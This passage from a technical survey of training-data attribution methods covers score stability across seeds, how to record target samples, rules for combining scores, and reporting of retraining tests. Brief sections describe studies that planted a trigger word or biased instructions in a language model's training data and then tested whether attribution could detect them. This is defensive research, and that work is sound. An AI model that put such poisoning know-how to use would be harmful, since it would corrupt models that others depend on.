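### Measures of stability

Let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the list of scores from run i, for one target sample and R runs. The first measure is the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

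$$S=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\left(\tau^{(i)},\tau^{(j)}\right)$$

The second compares only the k highest-scoring examples. If T_i is that set in run i, the overlap and the Jaccard similarity are

$$O_{ij}=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{k},\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i\cup T_j|}$$

The third is each training example's coefficient of variation, as in the opening table.

Adding two training examples to the table shows how the measures differ. C scores 0.3 with seed 1 and 0.4 with seed 3, and D scores −0.5 and −0.6. Seed 1 ranks the examples A, B, C, D, and seed 3 ranks them B, C, D, A, so the rank correlation is −0.2. The seeds' top-two lists share one example, so their overlap is 50% but their Jaccard similarity is 33%. A paper that reports "similarity of the top k" needs to specify which of these two measures it uses.

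Rank correlation can miss changes at the top of the ranking, which matter most to a reader. If the first of 50,000 examples moves to last place and the rest stay in order, the correlation is still 0.9999. Top-k overlap detects such a change, but it varies widely when k is small. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which varied the sample of prompts, the Jaccard similarity for the top five features ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. Overlap also needs to be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random selections of 10% of the data share 10% of their members on average.

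The coefficient of variation shows which examples are unstable, but it becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. If A had scored 3, 0 and −2.9, its coefficient would be almost 90, although its standard deviation would hardly have changed. Authors should also say how they calculate the standard deviation. The table divides by the number of runs minus one; dividing by the number of runs would lower A's coefficient from 3.0 to 2.4. It is safest to publish the score from every run, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

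### Averaging over runs

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much scores vary on two image datasets, each with two classes and about 1,000 training images. They changed the initial parameters, the data order or the batch size, one at a time. On the handwritten-digit dataset, influence-function scores from runs with different initial parameters had a rank correlation of only 0.01, compared with 0.83 for TracIn. Scores from retraining without each example, which researchers often treat as ground truth, had a correlation of 0.04.

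To address this, they averaged the scores over 20 models with different initial parameters and data orders. They tested this by comparing two averages from separate sets of 20 models. The table gives the rank correlation and the overlap of the top 10% for the digits.

| Method | Two single models | Two averages of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without each example | 0.05, 17% | 0.13, 26% |
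| Influence functions | 0.04, 29% | 0.00, 29% |
| TracIn | 0.75, 62% | 0.94, 82% |
| Dot product of final gradients | 0.60, 58% | 0.75, 87% |

Averaging scores across models helped most methods, but not influence functions. Damping may be part of the reason, since Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that small changes in it altered the influence scores a great deal. If the inverse Hessian produces huge scores for a few models, those models can also dominate the average.

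Stable scores may still be wrong. Representer point selection scores examples using the network's last hidden layer. In the second dataset, it gave much more stable scores than influence functions but failed to identify training images that the researchers had poisoned.

Noisier scores need more runs, because the standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. A team would need 144 training seeds to estimate A's mean score with a standard error of at most 0.25, but only one for B. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat each trained model as a random draw and each score as a random variable. They found that noise from the initial parameters and batches often overshadows the influence of a single example. They advise trusting only pairs of training and test examples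 whose influence is consistent across this noise, which exist but are rare. A researcher following this advice could make a claim about B but not about A.

### Influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes

An average still treats the spread between runs as a nuisance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the spread part of the definition. Training on a dataset 𝒟 produces a distribution of models, and therefore a distribution P of values for the measurement function. They define the distributional influence of example z_m as

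$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z_m)=\Delta\left(P_{\mathcal D},\,P_{\mathcal D\setminus z_m}\right)$$

where Δ is a chosen measure of the difference between the two distributions. It could be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance. For single numbers and equally many runs, a researcher computes this distance by sorting both lists, pairing the values in order and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

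To estimate the second distribution without retraining, they train several models on the full dataset and add the predicted change to each model's output. Suppose the target's loss is 10, 11 and 12 with the three seeds in the opening example:

| Training data | Loss with seeds 1, 2 and 3 | Mean | Variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 10, 11, 12 | 11 | 1.00 | |
| Without A | 14, 12, 10 | 12 | 4.00 | 1.29 |
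| Without B | 11.2, 12.0, 12.8 | 12 | 0.64 | 1.01 |

Removing either example raises the mean by 1. Removing A also makes the models disagree much more, while removing B brings them slightly closer together. The Wasserstein distance therefore ranks A as more influential.

Rankings from real experiments also depend on this choice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained models to rank random subsets of the training data by the effect of removing them. For handwritten digits, the top tenth of subsets ranked by the size of the change in the mean overlapped 54% with the top tenth ranked by Wasserstein distance. The overlap between the rankings by change in the mean and change in variance was 11%, about what chance would give. These percentages are rough because each ranking had 20 subsets, so the top tenth contained only two.

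The main practical experiment tested data pruning on ten image-recognition transformers, each trained on 50,000 photographs with a different seed. Influence scores were calculated with EK-FAC. In one version, each model was retrained without the 5,000 examples that were most harmful by its own scores. In the other, all ten models were retrained without the same 5,000 examples, chosen by average score. Each model kept its original seed. Both versions improved accuracy over training on all the data, and removing the shared set improved it more on average.

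If influence functions predicted individual runs perfectly, the separate lists should have done at least as well as the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the scores describe the distribution better than the single run. However, the average also uses ten times as many scores, which reduces every kind of random error in them. The experiment supports averaging but cannot fully separate the two explanations.

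They also used this approach to explain why influence estimates often fail to predict the effect of removing a single example. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, removing an example had a real effect, but it was tiny compared with the variation between seeds. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes approached 90%. The test covered only four removed examples and one target sample, and it used exact unrolled differentiation. The result applies to influence functions through their separate proof that the two methods converge after long training.

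Changes in variance were harder to predict, and in their tests only unrolled differentiation did so adequately. EK-FAC can also get the ranking right but the size of the changes badly wrong, an error that a distributional measure penalises but the usual LDS does not. They correct for this by rescaling the curvature matrix, using products of the true Hessian with training gradients. A team that reports distributional influence needs to give Δ, any such rescaling, the number of seeds, and the output and score for each seed.

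### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues begin with an example in which the mean effect of removing a data point is not enough to decide which one to remove. Removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 percentage point but only in one run out of ten, so the mean effect is the same. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, but someone who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one run will gain the full percentage point.

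They propose to define influence by how easily a statistical test can tell models trained with the data point from models trained without it. The test can make two errors. Let α be the probability that it reports a removal when nobody removed the point, and β the probability that it misses a real removal. If the outcomes follow two normal distributions with the same spread, one number describes the whole trade-off:

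$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so μ is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. With α = 5%, a test detects the removal 26% of the time if μ = 1 and 91% of the time if μ = 3. Panda and colleagues use results from data privacy theory to argue that training with many similar steps approaches this normal case, so they can rank examples by μ alone.

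Estimating μ by repeated training would take hundreds of runs, so their f-INE algorithm collects its data within one run:

1. After each epoch, it measures how similar the target's gradient is to the gradients of a random batch that includes the data point.
2. It does the same for a random batch without the data point.
3. It subtracts the similarities from an auxiliary model trained alongside the first, which removes the general trend of training.
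4. It tries a range of thresholds for separating the two resulting lists and keeps the μ with the largest magnitude.

To test f-INE, researchers added 50 biased instructions on each of two topics to an instruction dataset and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They compared f-INE with LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. For one topic, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the biased instructions in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS. Over three training seeds, f-INE's average coefficient of variation was 64% lower than that of LESS.

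These results suggest that the method finds useful signals, but the stability figure should be interpreted cautiously. Keeping the largest μ tends to push scores away from zero, which alone can lower the coefficient of variation. The measurements also come from successive stages of one run, not from independent training runs. In a simpler test with mislabelled digits, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn. To repeat an f-INE result, another team would need both models' seeds, the checkpoints, the thresholds, and a rule for handling thresholds where an error rate is 0 or 1, because the formula can then give an infinite value.

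### Recent tests of stability

Nautiyal's study, from October 2026, shows how much a result can change without any new training. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to answer one nonsense word with another, and released the test system as BehaviorTrace. In one test, Nautiyal checked whether the direction of a response's gradient could separate responses containing the planted word from other responses to the same prompt. The table gives the probability of ranking such a pair correctly after correcting for each response's fluency, where chance is 0.5.

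| Training seed | Gradient direction, first sample of responses | Gradient direction, fresh sample | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.446 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.526 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | not run | 0.737 |

For seed 1, the first sample of responses had a 95% confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700, so gradient direction seemed to work. A fresh sample from the same checkpoint gave 0.526, with an interval that included chance. The first interval came from resampling one set of responses, so it did not cover the variation between sets. The best measure and the models' behaviour also changed from one training seed to another. The three models produced the planted word on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

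Nautiyal recommends using several training seeds and several samples of responses, and notes that two samples per checkpoint are too few to separate variation between seeds from variation between samples. The study covers one small model family and one planted word. One finding that held for every seed was that the gradient of the planted word itself had a positive cosine similarity (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) with a target built from real responses.

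Claims about groups of examples may be easier to repeat. *From Behavior to Provenance*, the October 2026 study of models for tabular data, compares scores for 5,000 synthetic training tasks with scores grouped by the mechanisms that generated the tasks. Before grouping, it divides each run's scores by the sum of their absolute values, so that a run with large scores does not dominate. It also adjusts for how common each mechanism is. The table gives the average rank correlation between runs.

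| Method | Single tasks | Grouped by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method a little. Some of that gain is expected, because adding up many scores cancels part of their noise. The comparison mixes different seeds with different checkpoints, so it does not isolate the effect of the training seed. The paper's introduction gives 0.82 for single tasks and 0.86 for groups, but these figures match none of the rows. Still, influence functions were far more stable here than in the 2021 image experiments, so the method does not always produce near-zero agreement.

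*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a more favourable result for individual examples. Chen and colleagues traced the training data behind single attention heads, the components that let a language model use earlier tokens, in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They report that the highest-ranked training samples stayed highly consistent across random seeds, but the text gives no overlap figure and doesn't specify which seed they changed. If they changed the training seed, the result suggests that different runs depend on much the same data. If they changed only a seed inside the attribution method, such as the one for EK-FAC's sampled labels, the result shows that the method's own noise was small, but not whether another training run would give the same ranking.

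## Identifying the target samples and the rule for combining scores

Changing the target samples changes what an attribution experiment measures, whereas a new training seed changes only the scores for the same samples. "We traced the model's refusals of harmful prompts to its training data" could refer to any of thousands of prompts, and a single ranking of the training data also depends on how the team combined the scores for those prompts. The recommendations below are inferences from published experiments.

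### What to publish about each target

For a language model, the record of a target sample needs an identifier, the exact text, the prompt template around it, and the tokens used in the measurement function. For an image model, the record needs the cropped and resized image file and its label.

A target sample's template can affect its gradient more than its question does. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice of four letters, and the structured data format JSON. They compared loss gradients across the 35 datasets, using 64 examples from each. After correcting for noise in the individual gradients, they found a cosine similarity near 0.4 between gradients from different benchmarks with the same type of format. When the benchmark was the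 same but the type of format differed, the similarity was near zero, about the same as for two datasets with nothing in common. The pattern held in eight models from four families.

A method based on gradient similarity may therefore retrieve different training examples for the same trivia question if one team asks it with options A to D and another asks it as true or false. The experiment covered only English question answering. It also used no curvature matrix, so influence functions, which do use one, may depend less on format. Readers can test this only if a paper includes the full prompt.

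Small details of the scored tokens also matter. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr measured refusal in a Llama model as the log-probability that its reply begins with "I can't". The apostrophe has two Unicode forms, which produce different tokens, so they added the probabilities of both versions. The phrase covered about 88% of the refusals in their labelled data. A training example that taught the model to refuse with different wording could get a low score.

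The record should also include whether the model generated the output or somebody supplied it. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Scoring "Sydney" finds the data behind the mistake, while scoring "Canberra" finds the data that made the right answer more or less likely. In its tests on large models, *LoRIF* uses the models' own responses to 1,000 prompts sampled from an outside dataset and includes only the response tokens in the gradients.

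### How the choice of targets limits the conclusion

As part of the selection rule, researchers should report how many targets they considered, how many were dropped, and why. Some software drops targets without the user requesting it. Quirke and colleagues explain that Bergson leaves out responses with no reward when it attributes behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. Two of the rules for combining scores that Vitel and Chhabra propose ignore every target the model got wrong, so the resulting rankings describe the data behind the model's correct answers and are unsuitable for explaining its errors.

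Researchers often pick the targets with the highest loss because these are the failures they want to explain. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This size is 0.99 when p is 0.01 and 0.1 when p is 0.9, so high-loss targets tend to produce large scores. Some of these targets may also be garbled or mislabelled test items. Results from high-loss targets can explain the model's worst failures but not its typical behaviour.

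Choosing targets with a high loss can also make a useless intervention look successful. Some targets have a high loss in one training run only by bad luck, and would have a lower loss in a new run on the same data. If a team removes the examples its method flagged and retrains with a new seed, the loss on these targets will probably fall whether or not the flagged examples were harmful. Retraining on the full dataset with the new seed shows how much of the fall comes from luck.

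When a report shows only striking examples, readers cannot tell how many unremarkable ones it left out. To avoid relying on selected cases, *LoRIF* had another language model rate the top training example for each of its 1,000 random targets, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical or directly corresponding). The average was 3.04 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.91 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Showing only examples rated 5 would have made the results look much better. The ratings measure relevance, so they do not show whether the examples influenced the answers.

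Even random selection leaves uncertainty if there are too few targets. Habibi and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts refusal from 75 internal features of the Llama model, then estimated how each fine-tuning example would change the weights of those features. To check how much the weights depended on the prompts, they refitted the linear model on three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts. This test produced the Jaccard similarities of 0.25 to 0.67 mentioned earlier, which mean that any two of the refitted models shared two to four of their five features with the largest weights.

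The signs and overall pattern of the weights were more stable. Between 77% and 80% of the weights had the same sign in two samples, and the cosine similarity between the full sets of weights was about 0.8. It was therefore safer to claim that a feature predicts refusal or compliance than to claim that it was among the five most important.

The training examples' scores were also unstable. The average difference in score between examples that teach refusal and examples that teach harmless compliance ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its sign depended on the sample. Two larger sets, of 5,326 and 3,986 prompts, gave much more similar weights (a cosine similarity of 0.96), but they shared many prompts. Habibi and colleagues treat the comparison as indicative and recommend larger evaluation sets.

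### Tokens and sequences

The loss on a text is either the sum or the mean of its token losses. For a target sample, this choice multiplies all of its scores by the same number, so the ranking of training examples for that sample stays the same. Making the same choice for the training examples can change the ranking, because their lengths differ. If all token gradients had the same size and pointed in unrelated directions, going from 10 tokens to 100 would roughly triple the norm of the summed gradient and reduce the norm of the mean gradient to about a third.

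In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) selected fine-tuning data for language models. They averaged the loss over tokens, and short training examples received much higher scores. Models trained on data selected with these scores performed much worse. The researchers switched from the dot product to cosine similarity, which divides out the norms of both gradients.

Dividing by the gradient norm does not suit every method. When Habibi and colleagues tried it, the new scores correlated at −0.80 with the raw ones and reversed the expected order of refusal and compliance examples, so they kept the raw scores. This is a reasonable decision, but it means the expected order is no longer independent evidence for the method.

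A team can also keep a separate score for each token. When helpful and harmful tokens in a sequence cancel out, the total is near zero, but the token scores still show both effects. Quirke and colleagues scored the tokens in a fine-tuning dataset by their influence on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the 10% most influential tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

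### Target samples

Suppose the gradients of two target samples have norms of 10 and 1. Training example A scores 10 on the first target and 0 on the second, while B scores 0 and 2. The mean of the raw scores is 5 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. If we divide each score by the norm of the target's gradient, A's scores become 1 and 0, and B's remain 0 and 2. The mean is then 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks first.

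The raw mean predicts the change in the average loss, so targets whose loss responds strongly to the parameters get more weight. Dividing by the norm limits this effect. A developer who wants the lowest average loss has a reason to use the raw mean, while one who wants data that helps with many kinds of question may prefer the normalised version.

Other common rules give different results. The table applies when the method has no curvature matrix, the two target gradients are at right angles, A's gradient has norm 1 and points along the first target's gradient, and B's has norm 2 and points along the second's.

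| Rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 5 | 1 | A |
| Average the target gradients, then scale the result to norm 1 | 0.995 | 0.199 | A |
| Scale each target gradient to norm 1, then average | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Best rank on any target | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The phrase "normalised and averaged target gradients" could describe either the second or the third row, which rank the examples in opposite orders. Scaling after averaging divides the scores of A and B by the same number, so it cannot change their order. Quirke and colleagues print a sample configuration file with one line that turns on unit normalisation and another that selects the mean. Another team can use such a file to repeat the calculation with the same software version, but a reader cannot tell from those two lines alone which operation comes first.

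At a single checkpoint, influence is linear in the target's gradient, so scoring the average gradient once gives the same result as averaging the separate scores, with less computation. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives an example of such a target, defining the behaviour of interest as the sum of the losses over a test set. Nobody can recover the scores for individual targets from the combined result, so a team that uses this shortcut should also save the scores of some individual targets.

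Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, scored fine-tuning data for Llama-3-8B against equal numbers of targets from seven tests. They found that influence scores for some tests were orders of magnitude larger than for others. Under the selection rule from LESS, which averages scores within each test and takes the highest average across tests, the general-knowledge test MMLU had the highest influence more often than any other test.

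The resulting model, trained on 10% of the data, did no better on MMLU than a model trained on a random 10% (64.7% against 64.9%). It did worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems (62.0% against 65.0%). The high influence scores for MMLU therefore reflected a difference in scale between tests rather than a greater benefit from the selected data. The scoring method, taken from LESS, uses cosine similarity, which divides out the gradient norms, so that step alone does not put all targets on the same scale.

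Their alternative, BIDS, takes each target's scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then picks training examples one at a time, favouring targets that the examples already chosen serve badly. BIDS averaged 46.0% over the seven tests, against 44.4% for the LESS rule and 44.9% for random selection. Dai and colleagues report that both the normalisation and the step-by-step selection matter. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the ranking of examples when the rule is a plain average over targets, because it shifts every example's average by the same amount. It can change the ranking when the rule takes a maximum.

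Replacing scores with ranks removes differences in scale but also discards how far apart the scores are. Vitel and Chhabra tested a voting rule in which each target and layer gives k votes to the training example with the lowest influence, k − 1 to the next, and so on. The classification head had looked like a poor source of scores under averaging, but with TracIn on Mistral 7B, it rose from 12th place among the configurations to joint first under voting. The advice to avoid that layer therefore depends partly on the rule for combining scores.

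Voting made results worse for cosine similarity, so it is not a safe default. The number of votes, k, also matters. In Qwen-2.5, TracIn found the most bad examples with k between 10 and 50, while cosine similarity had a low point near 50. A report on a voting rule therefore has to include k.

*STRIDE* (2026) instead scores each of 100,000 training examples by its best rank on any target in a task, and puts the top 1,000 into the fine-tuning set. An example that ranks first on one target and last on all the others is chosen ahead of one that ranks second on every target. This rule suits tasks whose targets need different data. It also produces ties, since a task with 100 targets can have 100 examples with a best rank of 1, so the record should include the tie-breaking rule.

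### A group statistic as the target

Sometimes the behaviour of interest belongs to a whole group of targets. Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, studied models that predict people's age from brain scans or blood samples. The models train on people presumed healthy. If a model predicts 55 for a 50-year-old patient, the age gap is five years, and doctors may read a large gap as a sign of disease. The usual measure of how well the gap separates patients from matched healthy controls is Cohen's d:

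$$d=\frac{\bar g_{\rm patients}-\bar g_{\rm controls}}{s}$$

where ḡ is a group's mean age gap and s is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. Snel and Schulz used d itself as the measurement function and compared it with a simpler target, the difference in means without the division by s.

The two targets give individual patients different weights. With n people in each group, differentiating d with respect to one patient's age gap gives approximately

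$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial g_i}\approx\frac{1}{ns}\left(1-\frac{d\,u_i}{2}\right)$$

where u_i is the patient's distance above the patients' mean, in standard deviations. If d is 0.6, a patient two standard deviations below the mean has four times the weight of one two standard deviations above it, because raising an already high gap also increases the spread. The difference in means gives every patient the same weight.

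To test the effect, they retrained without the 10% of training subjects whose removal the method predicted would raise the target most. They used half of the patients and controls to calculate the scores and the other half to measure d. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

| Disease | Patients used for scoring | d before removal | Target: Cohen's d | Target: difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
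| Type 2 diabetes | 1,000 | 0.601 | 1.439 | 1.414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1,000 | 0.359 | 0.919 | 0.903 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 404 | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.390 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 84 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.926 |

Targeting d worked slightly better in the two large groups, but targeting the difference in means worked better in the two small ones, even though the test still measured d. For multiple sclerosis, it increased the gain from 0.20 to about 0.26. Snel and Schulz explain that a small group gives a noisy estimate of s, so the scores fit chance features of the people used for scoring. They recommend targeting the difference in means when that group is small.

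The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate sample size. Both large groups had blood data and both small groups had brain scans, so the type of data could also explain the pattern. Rerunning the diabetes experiment with 84 patients would separate the effect of sample size from that of data type. The table supports reporting the full formula of the statistic, the number of people in each group, and which of them the team used for scoring.

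### Checkpoints

LESS shows how many rules a single published score can contain. Xia and colleagues first trained a model for four epochs on a random 5% of the data and saved a checkpoint after each one. For a subtask j, such as one subject in MMLU, the score of training example z is

$$\mathrm{score}_j(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\left(\bar g_{ij},\,\Gamma_i(z)\right)$$

Here ḡ_ij is the average gradient of the subtask's targets at checkpoint i, Γ_i(z) is the Adam update for z, and η̄_i is the average learning rate in that epoch. Each example's final score is its maximum over subtasks, and the top 5% of examples go into the new training set.

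LESS uses cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, so no checkpoint can add more than its learning rate to the total. TracIn sums dot products, so one checkpoint with large gradients can dominate. LESS also averages the target gradients before scaling them, as in the second row of the table for A and B, so targets with large gradients still dominate within a subtask. Xia and colleagues use 9 targets for one benchmark and 285 for another, few enough to publish in full.

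### Models

Averages over several trained models, which teams use to reduce the noise from training seeds, also come in more than one form. For one training example, a single model's TRAK score is a product b × q. The factor q is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the example's correct class, and b contains the projected gradients. Park and colleagues average b and q separately over the models and then multiply the averages, mainly for numerical stability. This can even change the sign of a score:

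| | b | q | b × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The average score is −0.7, but TRAK's rule gives 1 × 0.5 = +0.5. The two results differ by the covariance of b and q across models, so they agree only when b and q are uncorrelated. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses a third rule that drops q and averages b, which would give +1 here. In its experiments, dropping q did not hurt predictions of retraining results and often improved them. One reason is that when a model is very confident, the correct class's probability can round to 1, which makes q and the whole score zero.

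Park and colleagues also train each model on a different random subset of the data, to handle duplicates better, and finally set small scores to zero. The description "TRAK scores averaged over ten models" therefore omits the order of averaging, the share of data in each subset, and the threshold. Saving b and q for each model would let a reader calculate all three versions.

### Groups of training examples

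Researchers combine the scores of many training examples to compare sources, authors or image classes. The sum estimates the effect of removing the whole group, and the mean estimates the effect of a typical member. The choice can reverse a ranking. A website with 10,000 pages that score 0.01 each ranks above one with ten pages that score 1 each by sum (100 versus 10) but below it by mean (0.01 versus 1).

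*GUDA* (2026) attributes the outputs of image-generating diffusion models to groups of training images and compares four rules for combining the scores of single images into a group score. The mean and the average of the ten highest scores worked best. The maximum agreed with the reference on the top group in 62.5% of cases and the median in 65.5%. The maximum depends on a single noisy score and is biased towards large groups, which have more chances to contain an extreme value. A report on group scores should therefore include the size of each group as well as the rule.

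### The candidate pool and the cut-off

A training example is "most influential" only in comparison with the others that the team scored. *LoRIF* covers up to 3.8 million candidates for a 70-billion-parameter model, all from supervised fine-tuning, and shortens long sequences to save computation. If the model learned a fact in pretraining, some fine-tuning example will still rank first for that fact, and a reader who does not know that the candidates exclude pretraining data may mistake it for the source.

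The pool is limited because calculating a gradient for every candidate takes a lot of compute. Grosse and colleagues (2023) compressed the gradients of many target samples to fit them in memory, so that they could use each training gradient for all the targets. *LoRIF* compresses and stores the training gradients instead, so later targets need no new pass over the training data. Its pool is still far smaller than a pretraining dataset.

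Filtering the candidates before computing any gradients takes less compute, but it limits what the ranking can show. Suppose a team explains an answer about lava and scores only documents that contain the word "lava". Every document in the ranking will share that word with the target, so the ranking cannot support a claim that influence depends on shared wording. The filter would also exclude a French article about volcanoes. The team could check for this problem by also scoring a random sample of the documents that the filter rejected.

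Random subsampling avoids that bias but usually misses the most influential documents. A 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one of the top ten. It can give a fair estimate of how influence is distributed over types of document, but its ranking only identifies the most influential documents within the sample.

Pools can also differ between runs of the same experiment. In the study of age prediction, Snel and Schulz drew a separate sample of 40,000 people from a larger population for each of the ten seeds. To examine who the method flagged, they converted each person's rank to a percentile, averaged it over the samples that included the person, and kept only people who appeared in at least five samples. For type 2 diabetes, 75% of the eligible people met this condition. The top 10% of the combined ranking contained 5,389 people, not the 4,000 a reader would expect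 from the pool size alone.

Readers also need the composition of the pool to tell whether a method favours a format or the pool simply contains a lot of it. Kim and colleagues analysed the selections that Xia and colleagues released. For MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, examples with step-by-step reasoning were 2.4 times as common.

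The top-k cut-off needs the same care. Bergson can search its stored gradients exactly or with a faster approximate method, which may miss some of the true top k. The scores may also be more reliable for roughly dividing examples than for ranking them exactly. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that TRAK's linear approximation and random projection can introduce large errors, so its ranking can differ considerably from the true one, though it still separates examples with a strong influence from those with a weak one.

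Their main results assume fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many modern networks. They also compare a target identical to the training example with a target unrelated to the training data, and most questions about real models fall between these extremes. Still, the theory suggests that "these 100 examples were among the strongest" is a safer claim than "the third example mattered more than the seventh".

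Publishing the scores on both sides of the cut-off lets readers judge how easily the list could change. If example 100 scores 0.812 and example 101 scores 0.811, a small change in damping or a different seed could easily swap them. A swap is less likely if they score 0.8 and 0.2.

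## Reporting the test against retrained models

Teams usually check whether their scores are right by changing the training data, retraining the model and comparing the outcome with the prediction. A complete record of how they calculated the scores cannot replace this check. The three main versions are leave-one-out retraining, which removes a single example; the LDS, which uses random subsets of the data; and removal tests, which delete the examples that a method ranked highest. Each has settings that can change its result.

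### Leave-one-out retraining

In an appendix to the ASTRA paper, Andrew Wang and colleagues define the expected leave-one-out effect as the average outcome over training runs without the example, minus the average outcome over runs with the full dataset. If outcomes vary between runs with standard deviation s, and each average covers R independent runs, the difference has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/R}$$

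Suppose removing a document raises the target's loss by 0.01, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. To bring the standard error of the estimated difference down to 0.005, a team needs 800 runs with the full dataset and another 800 for each document it removes. Using the same seeds with and without the document reduces this number if the paired runs stay similar. Researchers disagree about how much leave-one-out tests can establish for neural networks, partly because the tests require so many runs.

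The report should list the removed examples and explain how the team chose them, since removing highly ranked examples tends to have a larger effect than removing random ones. It should also state how many runs each condition had, how much their results varied, and whether the runs shared seeds.

For simple models the test can be exact. Snel and Schulz predicted age with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, which let them calculate the exact effect of removing each of 40,000 people. The top 10% by influence score and the top 10% by exact effect differed in fewer than 50 of about 4,000 people.

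### What an LDS report needs

For the LDS, a report should give the number of random subsets, their size, and the number of training seeds per subset. Subset size matters because scores can predict the effects of some changes to the data better than others. Park and colleagues calculated TRAK scores using random halves of the data and found that the scores still predicted results for other subset sizes, but with a lower correlation.

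The team should also publish the list of examples in each subset. A random seed is a weaker substitute because it recreates the subsets only with the same code and the same order of examples. At one bit per example, the lists for 100 subsets of a dataset with 50,000 examples take only 625 kilobytes. The outputs of the retrained models are also small, and with both files a reader can recalculate the LDS without training anything.

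Researchers also choose how long to train on each subset. A model trained on half the data takes half as many steps as the original if the number of epochs is fixed, but sees each remaining example about twice as often if the number of steps is fixed. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fixed the number of steps and pointed out that the model then sees each required fact less often as the subset grows.

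The report should also give the formula for the measurement function used in this test. The appendix to the ASTRA paper defines its "correct-class margin" as minus the log-odds of the correct class, so it falls as the model's confidence in that class rises. With that formula, a positive removal score marks a helpful example, though a reader going by the word "margin" would think it marked a harmful one. For GPT-2, Andrew Wang and colleagues used the training loss instead.

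Finally, the report should name the type of correlation and say how the team combined the targets. The usual approach is to compute a correlation for each target and average them. Pooling all targets into one correlation can give a much higher number, because a method may correctly predict that one target has a higher loss than another without predicting how the data affects either. Papers may also report correlations on different scales. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports an average LDS of 5.58 for some parts of an image generator. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so this is presumably a percentage, equal to 0.0558.

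### How the number of subsets sets the precision

If the scores have no relation to the outcomes, the Spearman correlation for one target still varies around zero by chance. With M subsets, its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M-1}}$$

The table applies this to some published designs.

| Experiment | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Retrained models | Standard error for one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
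| *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Andrew Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Andrew Wang and colleagues, handwritten digits | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| Andrew Wang and colleagues, concrete strength | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.10 |

Weiyi Wang and colleagues also used 50 retrained models in their hyperparameter study. Quirke and colleagues used 400 in their comparison of methods on GPT-2, which gives a standard error of 0.05 if each model had its own subset. The concrete experiment had twice that standard error with 25 times as many models. Repeated seeds make each outcome more reliable but add no new subsets to the ranking.

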